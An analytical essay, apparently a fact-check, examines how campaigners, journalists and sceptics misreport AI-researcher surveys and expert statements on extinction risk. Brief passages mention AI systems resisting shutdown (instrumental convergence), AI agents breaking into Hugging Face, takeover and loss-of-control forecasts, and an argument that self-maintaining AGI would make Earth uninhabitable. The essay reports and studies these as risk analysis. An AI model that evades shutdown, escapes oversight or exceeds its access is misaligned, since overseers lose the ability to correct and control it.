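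Sundin overcorrected. His main argument was that the question had a response rate of 4%, based on 162 answers from 4,271 people invited. That repeats the mistake of counting people who never saw the question as refusals, although such a small sample does make the 50% figure imprecise. Sundin's title is also too strong, because the survey cannot establish whether half of all AI researchers see a 10% risk.

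He had a stronger case when he asked why campaigners had chosen this question. In 2022 its median was twice that of the general question, so anyone quoting medians could double the reported risk by picking it. The choice makes much less difference to the claim that half of the respondents gave 10% or more. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the share as 48% on the overall-impact question, which was put to everyone.

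The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also checked the claim and was not convinced by the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who had taken part in it, complained that the questions' wording made it obvious the organisers did not want an unbiased answer. His complaint has some force against the direct questions, which mention only disaster, but less against the overall-impact question, which listed good outcomes first and still led respondents to give the worst one a substantial probability.

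The claim rested on a small sample, but later rounds with far more answers supported it on the direct questions. The share was 51% on the loss-of-control question in 2023 and 51% again across the three direct questions in 2024. "Half of respondents" is therefore a fair summary of the direct questions, but by the time the book appeared in 2025 it was too high for the broader question, where the share had dropped to 38%.

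The version of the claim on the website for If Anyone Builds It correctly refers to "respondents" and quotes the survey's own words, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". But it uses the 48% figure from 2022, although AI Impacts had published a lower figure more than a year before the book came out. It also describes the sample as 738 conference "attendees". They had written conference papers, and 559 of them answered this question.

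*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal published the same autumn, has none of these faults. In one sentence, it gives the 2023 result, attributes it to survey respondents, and adds that the result was conditional on AI being able to outperform humans on all tasks.

### PauseAI's 14%

PauseAI opens its page on extinction risk by claiming that AI researchers "on average believe" there is a 14% chance of very bad outcomes once we build a superintelligent AI. The figure matches the mean answer to the 2022 survey's question about overall impact, but the median was 5%, and AI Impacts reports that a quarter of respondents answered 0%. The sentence will therefore mislead most readers, who will take it to describe a typical researcher.

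The change from HLMI to superintelligence is less obvious and harder to defend. PauseAI describes superintelligence as AI "vastly more intelligent than humans", but a machine only slightly better and cheaper than people could qualify as HLMI. AI Impacts treated the two as different and asked how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow HLMI. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Many respondents evidently thought HLMI might exist for decades without such machines.

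PauseAI reported an estimate of the risk from superintelligence, which AI Impacts did not ask researchers for. Nobody knows what they would have answered, and the number might well have been higher. For example, a researcher might give disaster a 6% chance if HLMI exists, believe that only superintelligence could cause it, and give superintelligence a 60% chance of following HLMI. Her estimate of disaster if superintelligence exists would then be 10% (0.06 ÷ 0.60). PauseAI may therefore have understated the fear it was trying to convey.

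PauseAI also misquotes the survey. Participants saw the words "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", but PauseAI quotes them as "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" and, on its polls page, as "really bad outcomes (such as human extinction)". These versions are milder than the original, so they don't exaggerate the danger. However, they make it harder to distinguish this category from the survey's separate "on balance bad" category, to which participants gave an average probability of 17%.

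The sentence has no date either, so readers cannot tell that the 14% belongs to 2022 and had fallen to 9% a year later.

### The engineers and the plane

PauseAI follows the 14% figure with a question, also in its FAQ, about boarding a plane that engineers think might crash. Other campaigners have used the same comparison with the "half of AI researchers" claim. Replacing 14% with the median of 5% would hardly weaken the comparison, since few passengers would accept a one in twenty chance of a crash. If Anyone Builds It similarly argues on its website that a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. PauseAI therefore gains very little from leaving out the median.

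The comparison of AI researchers to aircraft engineers is a bigger problem than the number. An aircraft engineer estimates the risk of a crash from a design that she can inspect and test. Sundin objected in 2023 that nobody had even a blueprint for AGI, and that asking AI researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. He was right that the comparison makes the survey seem more authoritative than it is. But the fact that researchers are guessing doesn't strengthen the case for building AGI.

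The plane comparison also omits the possible benefits of AI, so although it illustrates why a small chance of disaster matters, it summarizes the researchers' answers poorly. On the same question, participants gave an extremely good outcome a mean probability of 24% and a median of 10%, compared with 14% and 5% for an extremely bad one. A patient might reasonably accept a 5% chance of dying in an operation that could cure her. PauseAI could answer that she risks only her own life, whereas the companies building AI would put everyone at risk without asking. That is a strong reply, but it is an argument about consent and doesn't depend on a survey of researchers.

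### PauseAI's polls page and p(doom) list

PauseAI is more careful on the pages where it collects evidence. A 2024 copy of its polls page gives both the mean and the median for the 2022 survey. In its *List of p(doom) values*, PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. It also notes that the machine-learning researchers' figure is a mean and that the medians were 5–10%, and it labels a survey of AI engineers "methodology may be flawed".

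The layout of the list weakens these warnings. PauseAI ranks named people and groups by their estimates and places familiar dangers among them, including Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumping. Anyone can check how often gunshot wounds kill, but the estimates beside them are opinions about differently defined events. PauseAI's definition of doom, at the top of the list, is broad enough to include social collapse after a cyberattack. AI Impacts' respondents would not necessarily have counted that as extinction or permanent disempowerment.

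The polls page has a more serious fault in its entry for 2023, where PauseAI gives an average p(doom) between 14% and 19.4%, "depending on how the question is phrased". This range appears to cover the three direct questions. The mean was 14.4% for the 100-year question and 16.2% for the general question, so the 19.4% presumably comes from the question about losing control. PauseAI leaves out the overall-impact question, although it uses that question in the entry for 2022, one line above. Anyone comparing the two entries would conclude that researchers had become more worried, but the mean for the overall-impact question, which both surveys asked, had fallen by five points.

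PauseAI could fairly argue that the direct questions are closer to what people mean by p(doom). But it would then need to use them for both years, or tell readers the question had changed. PauseAI also gives no median for 2023, although it gave one for 2022.

PauseAI later removed two results from the page. One was the survey of AI engineers and startup founders, in which more than 60% had a p(doom) above 25%. The other was a Rethink Priorities poll in which 50% of Americans supported a pause and 25% opposed one. In the later copy, PauseAI reports that American support for a government-mandated pause had risen from 56% to 66% in a different series of polls. Removing the 50% figure therefore helped its case. But the engineer survey, whose method PauseAI itself doubted, had provided one of the most alarming figures on the page, so the two deletions do not look like an attempt to keep only the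 favourable results.

PauseAI also reworded one result. In the older copy, it reported that only 18% of the 2022 respondents thought the control problem was not important. In the later one, it gives the equivalent figure of 82% who think it important. AI Impacts had asked about Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI could pursue badly specified goals at people's expense, and 4% called this no real problem while 14% called it an unimportant one. The 82% includes 24% who chose "moderately important". PauseAI does not mention that 40% thought the problem less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI, and only 27% thought it more valuable.

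### Stop AI's 14–30%

Stop AI made the plainest error, and one of its organisers admitted it. In October 2024 the group announced that it would blockade the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. In its press release, it said that AI experts in polls had given a 14–30% chance that building AGI would cause human extinction.

The lower figure was the mean on AI Impacts' 100-year question. The upper figure was the median from a 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, which PauseAI lists with 44 participants. A range from one survey's mean to another's median has no clear meaning. Using both medians would have given a range of 5% to 30%. A gap that wide mainly reflects disagreement between machine-learning authors and safety specialists, which readers could not learn from a single range for "AI experts".

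The press release described both surveys' questions inaccurately. The 100-year question was about "future AI advances", without assuming that anyone builds AGI, and its outcome included disempowerment. The safety researchers estimated the existential risk from AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended. Their median answer to another question, about the risk from too little technical research, was 20%. Stop AI used only the higher of the researchers' two medians, whereas PauseAI gives both and notes that individual answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%.

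Remmelt Ellen, a Stop AI organiser, doubted the figures before anyone complained. In a forum post that accompanied the press release, he wrote that the two numbers did not belong in one range and that the smaller survey had a self-selection problem. He described an argument with the colleague who had supplied the figures. The colleague thought researchers understated the risk because they did not want to believe their profession could end the world. Ellen replied that they could as easily be overstating it, having spent decades in a field where people kept promising powerful AI. He also thought quoting experts' guesses was a bad way to find out the truth.

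A critic then pointed out that the AI Impacts median was 5%. He called the figures false or knowingly misleading and thought it "fair to call them lies". Ellen went back to the paper, found that the 14.4% was a mean, and agreed that he had made a mistake in checking his colleague's number. He thanked the critic and said he would add a correction.

The critic was only partly right. The 14% was a real result, and Ellen seems to have believed that it was a median, so the mix-up looks like carelessness. The charge is stronger for the 30%. Ellen knew about the self-selection when the press release came out, but he put his warning in a forum post that journalists and passers-by who read the release were unlikely to see. Whether leaving out such a warning is dishonest depends on what an activist owes a mass audience, but the range was wrong regardless.

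### Errors that make researchers look calmer

Sceptics and journalists have made similar mistakes that understate experts' concern. The most common is to read the 5% median as the share of experts who see a serious risk. Grace warned against this in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, pointing out that nearly half of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%.

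The UCL survey is easy to misread in a similar way. It asked AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?", and 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, chose a title that overstates this result: *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The answers don't show that the other 97% were unworried about existential risk. By that reasoning, about 96% would be unconcerned about privacy and 89% about malicious use, even though malicious use was the most common answer. Only 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

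Karanam is more careful in the article itself, where she writes that 3% were "most worried" about existential risk and that this figure "doesn't tell the full story". Another 4% mentioned the alignment and control of AI, and 1% a loss of human agency or meaning. If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, the three would total 8.4%, just below misinformation, which ranked third at 8.8%. The low rank of existential risk therefore depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. The UCL team ran its survey in the summer of 2024, according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025). AI Impacts' latest round came only a few months later, so changing opinion cannot explain much of the contrast between the two sets of results.

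Sundin, too, made a mistake while correcting others. In his summary he wrote that on the overall-impact question "twice as many" respondents believed in a good outcome as in a bad one. He had counted 110 people who gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance and 50 who gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. At least 399 of the 559 people who answered gave neither outcome that high a chance, so the ratio leaves out most respondents.

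News reports on the 2023 survey contained simpler errors. IFLScience called the 5% median the "mean" prediction, although the mean was much higher. Semafor reported that a majority saw "a 5% chance" of an existential threat, although that majority, 58%, had answered 5% or more. Gizmodo reported that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero possibility", but that half had given an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, and others had presumably given it between zero and 5%. All three errors made researchers seem less worried than they were. Scientific American ran the headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, although its subtitle said only that the survey "may have been biased" towards alarm.

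The Hungarian outlet Portfolio reported the survey accurately in the same amount of space. It told readers that the 2024 question covered lasting disempowerment as well as extinction, and that the percentages were experts' estimates of the probability of an unprecedented event, which nobody can calculate from past cases.

### Two accurate sentences

An activist who wants to replace the "half of AI researchers" claim could write:

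> Half the AI researchers who answered a 2024 survey saw at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it.

This wording is only three words longer than Harris's sentence. It names the right group and outcome, and it is based on 1,489 answers, so the objection about a tiny sample no longer applies.

PauseAI could replace its 14% with the results of the general question from the same survey:

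> Their middle estimate was 10%, and their average, which a few very high answers pull up, was 18%.

Both numbers are higher than the ones PauseAI took from the 2022 survey, so in this case the accurate version is also more alarming. A careful writer would also mention that only a tenth of the invited researchers replied.

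## Do experts agree that AI threatens human extinction?

Campaigners often leave out the survey figures and tell people that experts warn of extinction. A listener can take this to mean that many prominent experts take the danger seriously, that most experts do, or that the field has settled the question, as climate scientists have settled whether humans are warming the planet. The first claim is true, the second is true only if taking the danger seriously means something fairly modest, and the third is false.

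### What the signers of the 2023 statement agreed to

The usual evidence for the first claim is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published in May 2023. Its signers wanted the world to treat the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to Vox's *Why a military AI-enabled drone went rogue in a simulation*, the signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun, who did not share their concern.

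The organisers deliberately chose the word "extinction". Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said they avoided "existential risk" because it "can mean a lot of things to a lot of different people" (MIT Technology Review, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, 2023). Because the statement uses the word "extinction", signers can't claim they were thinking only of an economic crisis.

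The sentence contains no probability, date or remedy, so people who put the chance of extinction this century anywhere from 1% to 90% could sign it. One signer, the philosopher Karina Vold, had set out the basic argument for concern in a 2017 paper. The argument has three premises, which are that humans might build a machine that can outsmart them, that they might be unable to control it, and that it might do things they do not want. A person can accept all three and still expect things to turn out well. Signing did not commit anyone to a pause, and the company heads who signed went on building larger models.

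ControlAI's phrase "on par with nuclear war" goes beyond the sentence the signers endorsed, which lists AI beside nuclear war as a priority without comparing the size of the two risks. Governments can give two dangers equal attention even when one is much less likely, for instance because they have neglected the less likely one. The misreading isn't confined to activists. In the abstract of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field writes that leading laboratories and scientists have cited "existential risks comparable to nuclear war".

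ControlAI could fairly reply that nobody puts a one-in-a-billion risk next to nuclear war. The signatures are good evidence that many eminent people consider extinction a real possibility. The phrase "top AI experts", without "some" or "many", is harder to defend, because LeCun is as eminent as the two prizewinners who signed. The signatories also included people with no expertise in AI, such as a former president of Estonia. Journalists disagreed at the time about what the statement showed. Vox's writer welcomed "a growing consensus that this is a problem", while MIT Technology Review reported that such views "split the field".

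### What the pause letter and the 2025 statement asked for

An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on developing models more powerful than GPT-4, and for more work on making existing systems reliable, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023). Its signers had different reasons, so a signature is poor evidence that the signer expected extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed it, though he rejects the idea that AI will soon wipe out humanity. Elon Musk also signed, and within weeks announced a competitor to ChatGPT.

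Some researchers whose work the letter cited objected to it at the time. Its first footnote listed *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, to support a sentence about the profound risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had written the paper with Angelina McMillan-Major, criticised the letter publicly. They had written about biased training data, environmental costs and people mistaking fluent text for understanding, and they did not think language models had anything like human intelligence. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the footnote also listed, objected to its use too. She had argued that AI could do serious damage without reaching human level.

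Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the letter, told Reuters that citing someone meant claiming their support only for that sentence, not for the whole letter. Citation normally works this way, but his reply doesn't answer the complaint about citing *Stochastic Parrots*, because the paper's authors disputed the sentence too.

In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio also signed it. The statement is far better evidence that some leading researchers want development to stop than the 2023 sentence is. But its preamble listed several concerns, including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and extinction, and a signer might care mainly about the first two.

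Under the terms of the 2025 statement, disagreement about safety is a reason to keep the ban, so its organisers did not need to show that experts agree about the danger. Activists who use this argument can admit that the field is divided without weakening their case, but those who claim a consensus on extinction have to prove it.

### Do most experts take the risk seriously?

In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, about half of the respondents gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Most people would say that these respondents take the risk seriously, but someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance still thinks it probably won't happen.

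Field's survey of 111 AI experts shows how much the answer depends on the question. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The 77% and 43% add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of participants must have held both of those views, which are compatible. An activist citing the first figure and a sceptic citing the second would therefore be describing some of the same people.

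Fewer experts agree when the claim is worded more strongly. According to Fortune, 36% of researchers in a survey published by Stanford University in April 2023 thought that entrusting AI with important decisions could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe".

Agreement that AI is risky doesn't bring agreement about how fast to develop it either. When Field asked his participants when developers should build AGI, 51% answered as fast as possible (23%) or soon (28%), while 49% chose "eventually, but not soon" (42%) or never (7%). It is defensible to say that most AI researchers think the risk deserves attention, but saying that most of them "warn of extinction" overstates how alarmed and united they are.

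### Why the comparison with climate science fails

Field draws a parallel with climate change in his introduction. He writes that scepticism about climate science delayed action and that scepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic". He adds that undue alarm could also do harm.

The comparison with climate change works as a warning about the dangers of delay, but AI researchers do not have the kind of agreement that climate scientists have. In 2021, after more than thirty years of assessing the research, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Thermometers, satellites and ice cores had already recorded that warming. Nobody can measure extinction from AI in this way, so researchers have to forecast what systems that do not yet exist would do and whether people could stop them. Extinction from AI is more comparable to the worst outcomes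 of climate change, such as the collapse of civilisation, and climate scientists have no consensus on how probable those are.

The institutions are also much younger. The United Nations created its scientific panel on AI only in 2025, with 40 members. The nearest thing to an IPCC assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned and Bengio chairs. The 2026 edition, published in February, reports that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, and that there is wide disagreement about how likely one is. Bengio is among the most worried of the leading researchers, so the fact that a report he chairs describes this disagreement is strong evidence that it is real.

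Several well-known researchers reject the extinction warnings, for different reasons. Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the year's incidents on poor human oversight and badly designed test environments, and called them "totally preventable". His view has hardly changed since 2023, when he called such fears "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun has started his own AI company, AMI Labs, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, as do the company heads he criticises.

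In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, and he regards many present risks as serious. But he argues that a machine with both the intelligence and the motive to harm people would still have to kill every one of them, and he has never seen a convincing explanation of how it would. He describes the attempt in Yudkowsky and Soares's book as weak. His argument applies only to extinction and doesn't rule out AI killing a very large number of people or taking power from them.

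Other critics may not have updated their remarks. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that there was no more evidence for existential risk than in 1950. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the debate "an absurd use of our time". Both spoke three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. So activists and sceptics who quote them now should give the date.

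One of PauseAI's flyers says "There is not complete consensus". This is much better than implying that all top experts agree, and few campaigners volunteer such a caveat. The wording still favors the activists' side a little, because "not complete" suggests that only a few experts dissent. "Experts disagree widely" would be more accurate, since nearly half of the respondents in the 2024 survey put the risk below 10%.

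### Are the sceptics uninformed?

Some activists and safety researchers argue that experts disagree because sceptics have never studied the problem. Field designed his survey partly to test this. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

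One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same useful things along the way. For example, a machine meant to cure a disease and one meant to make money would both have a reason to avoid being switched off. Most arguments for existential risk rely on this idea, yet 63% of the participants had at most heard of it, compared with 33% for the alignment problem.

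Field overstates the gap in his abstract, where he writes that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and at least 37% knew at least a little about it. Participants may also have understood the idea without knowing the name, since 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

People who knew the safety literature tended to be slightly more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15% believed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 participants were familiar with it, so the 15% is about four people. The correlations Field reports between familiarity and concern are weak, though he calls the link strong. The strongest, −0.30, was between knowing about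 instrumental convergence and believing that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, which means that familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. Knowing about instrumental convergence was barely correlated (0.09) with agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But worry could also lead people to read about AI safety. Recruitment may have strengthened the correlation between familiarity and worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the fellowship programme that also paid for the survey, and ten people who are both very well read in the subject and very worried can create a modest correlation among 111 people. Field acknowledges that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

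His survey included an experiment that could have helped separate the two explanations. Participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. If sceptics had not encountered the arguments before, reading them should have changed some minds, but opinions barely changed. The test was weak, though, because each text took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the last part of the survey.

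Older results suggest that ignorance of the arguments does not fully explain why experts disagree. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey of people who worked on AI safety and governance, all of whom presumably knew the arguments. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

The most worried participants in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with the methods of ordinary machine learning. A sceptic might conclude that they fear AI because they do not know how it works, but that inference would be no better than the similar accusation against sceptics. Field's data show that the two camps have read different things, but they do not show that reading more would change either camp's mind.

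### What Coxon claimed and what others confirmed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years of research there and at OpenAI. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote, and he gave the date as "the end of the decade". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* has this wording, so WLRN misquoted him as saying "in a decade". His post received more than 150 million views within days.

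Coxon made a claim about what people believe, and he gave no probability. Most of the argument that followed mixed the question of whether AI developers fear extinction with the separate question of whether that fear is justified.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His reply confirmed the belief but gave a different deadline, 2036. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models was low and that his concern was superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying there was "no risk of extinction" right now, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

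Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Marcus notes that OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar remark. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The quotation does not specify where the two agree.

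Paul Christiano described a somewhat different danger from human extinction, although his statement is often counted as another confirmation of that threat. Chivers (2026) covered it in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If developers built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* notes that he did not repeat Coxon's criticism of particular companies. He had just joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

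Permanent loss of control is an existential risk even if many people survive it, so Christiano supported Coxon's alarm. But he was giving his own forecast, not reporting what employees believe. He had been worried for years. In 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10–20%. By November 2026, he thought a takeover was roughly as likely as not if companies built AI as fast as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hoped the world would do better than that.

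All this is good evidence that fear of extinction is common among safety researchers and senior staff at Anthropic, and that some people at OpenAI share it. It is much less clear how common the fear is among everyone who builds AI, because people who agree with a famous post have more reason to reply to it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) was headlined as nine AI experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon", but the views of nine experts don't show what thousands of their colleagues think.

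A BBC report, which the Albanian site Mesazhi relayed in *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, quotes several sceptics who have worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Some of them laughed at the warnings. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, said employees had not suddenly woken up the previous week fearing that AI would kill everyone. He meant partly that the idea was old, so his remark doesn't rule out that some of them had feared it for years. Marcus probably describes the situation best when he accepts Coxon as a witness to thinking that is common at the two companies but "presumably not universal".

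### Who rejected the warning?

At a defence industry conference, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". 杨 reports in *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类* that Michael attributed the anxiety to fear of data centres and of change, and argued that markets, cooperation within the industry and work with government could reduce the harms. He did not deny that Anthropic's researchers were afraid. Michael was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time and had moved about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work away from the company.

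The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposes the story of extinction on everyone else. Many people suspect that such warnings are advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Coxon anticipated this suspicion, writing that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He also gave up money to speak, leaving two months before he would have received his shares in Anthropic. That is good evidence of his sincerity, but the company could still gain from the attention. Marcus accepts that the fear is genuine and also believes that a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer.

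Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, did not directly answer Hubinger's 10% figure, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). They argued in an essay that safety cannot depend on alignment alone. They said developers should confine and monitor AI systems in case alignment fails, organisations should use AI to detect attacks by other AI, and operators of water and power supplies should prepare to recover from attacks that succeed. They rejected both the fatalism they saw among safety researchers and the dismissiveness they saw among cybersecurity experts.

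Kapoor and Narayanan offer no estimate of their own, but their argument is still relevant to Hubinger's reasoning. He was worried because nobody has a plan to align superintelligence. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, failing to align it need not lead to extinction, because other defences could contain the damage. Hubinger could answer that a superintelligent system would get through those defences. They disagree mainly about how much more capable AI could become than the people and machines defending against it.

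### How one researcher's estimate became a fact

Hubinger clearly labelled the 10% as his own opinion. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, an explainer from the Wall Street Journal, correctly attributed it to him. Other outlets were less careful, including the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, and the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, in *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. A protester in London later cited a "10 per cent chance" within the decade as though it were an established fact.

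| Version | Whose estimate | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | "The people building AI" | None, only "could" | End of the decade |
| Hubinger's reply | His own | More than 10% | Next ten years |
| TRT Haber, headline | Nobody's | More than 10% | None |
| The News International, line under the headline | Anthropic's | More than 10% | None |
| Népszava | A former Anthropic employee's | 10% | Next ten years |
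| Protester in London | Nobody's | 10% | Within the decade |

Népszava apparently treated Coxon, who had left Anthropic, and Hubinger, who still worked there, as one person. The News International presented one employee's opinion as an "admission" by his company. TRT Haber named Hubinger in the article, but anyone who saw only the headline would have thought the probability was a finding.

There is no way to tell which version the protester had heard. The change from "more than 10%" to "10%" is minor and, if anything, makes the claim milder. "Within the decade" could mean within the next ten years, as Hubinger wrote, or by 2030, which was Coxon's deadline. If the protester meant 2030, they would have combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline.

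The most misleading change is the omission of Hubinger's name. A listener who hears that there is a 10% chance will assume that somebody calculated it, as a forecaster calculates the chance of rain from many similar days. Hubinger had no such data. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that insiders are putting numbers on something they have no framework for estimating. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Hinton thought 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, but he was also giving a judgement. The protester could have said truthfully that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic puts the chance above 10%, and a crowd would probably have found that at least as alarming.

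## Is catastrophe as certain and as near as some activists say?

In October 2024 Stop AI told the press that the probability of AGI causing human extinction was "greater than 99%". Most pause activists claim less. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, put his own p(doom) at about 40%, and PauseAI explains in its list of such estimates that the remaining 60% "consists largely of" the chance that people manage to pause. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, though it sounds as certain as Stop AI's figure. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign because they think people can still prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

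Some people also support a ban without being certain of disaster. The essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and describes extinction as "not guaranteed" but possibly more likely than not.

Stop AI has expressed varying certainty about extinction. In a July 2025 press release, the group left out the 99% figure and argued that developers bear the burden of proof because no experiment can show that a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever (Stop AI, 2025). By January 2026, it said on its Bluesky page only that superintelligence "could lead to the end of all human life". But in its written proposal, it still treats extinction as certain if AGI development continues.

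### How a conditional claim becomes a forecast

Suppose an activist thinks there is a 40% chance that someone will build superintelligence this century, and a 95% chance that everyone dies if they do. Her probability of extinction from superintelligence this century is then 38% (0.40 × 0.95). A journalist who reports that she expects extinction with 95% probability has more than doubled her estimate. A sceptic who hears "38%" and concludes that she thinks superintelligence would probably be safe has overlooked that the figure includes a 60% chance that nobody builds it this century.

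Meindertsma's 40% may imply a much higher estimate of the risk if nobody pauses. If a pause would always prevent disaster, and the chance of a pause makes up 50 of his remaining 60 percentage points, then there is a 50% chance that nobody pauses, and disaster follows in 80% of those cases (40 out of 50). "Largely" could mean anything from just over 30 points to all 60, which would put his estimate for a world without a pause between 57% and 100%. He may therefore be nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about a world without a pause, but more hopeful that a pause will happen.

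On its website, If Anyone Builds It criticises p(doom) for mixing up whether the world can prevent catastrophe with whether it will. One person may give a high number because they think catastrophe cannot be prevented, and another because they think it can be but won't. Listeners who assume the first meaning may give up, so the forecast could help cause a disaster that people could have prevented. Activists therefore have a practical reason to say which assumption they are making.

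### The argument behind the 99%

Stop AI argued in a press release that extinction was more than 99% likely because nobody could prove that an AGI would never want something fatal to humans. This does not follow, since nobody can prove that a bridge will stand forever either, and that does not make it 99% likely to collapse. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, called the press release's argument "a reasoning leap" and gave a different one that he had worked on with fellow researcher Forrest Landry.

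Its name is substrate needs convergence, a substrate being the material that something is made of. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets it out in nine steps without taking a position on whether it is true. In a shorter form, the argument runs as follows:

1. AGI becomes machinery that does every job needed to maintain itself, including mining, manufacturing and generating power, so it no longer depends on human workers.
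2. This machinery repairs, copies and rewrites itself and learns new code from its surroundings. Some of the changes have effects that it did not foresee.
3. Parts that happen to behave in ways that help them last and multiply become more common, whatever goals the system started with.
4. To prevent this, the system would have to detect, predict and correct the effects of its own parts on the outside world. The control it needs is always greater than the control that any system can have.
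5. Machines need conditions that kill people, such as the temperatures and chemicals used to make silicon chips. As the machinery drifts towards meeting its own needs, it eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable.

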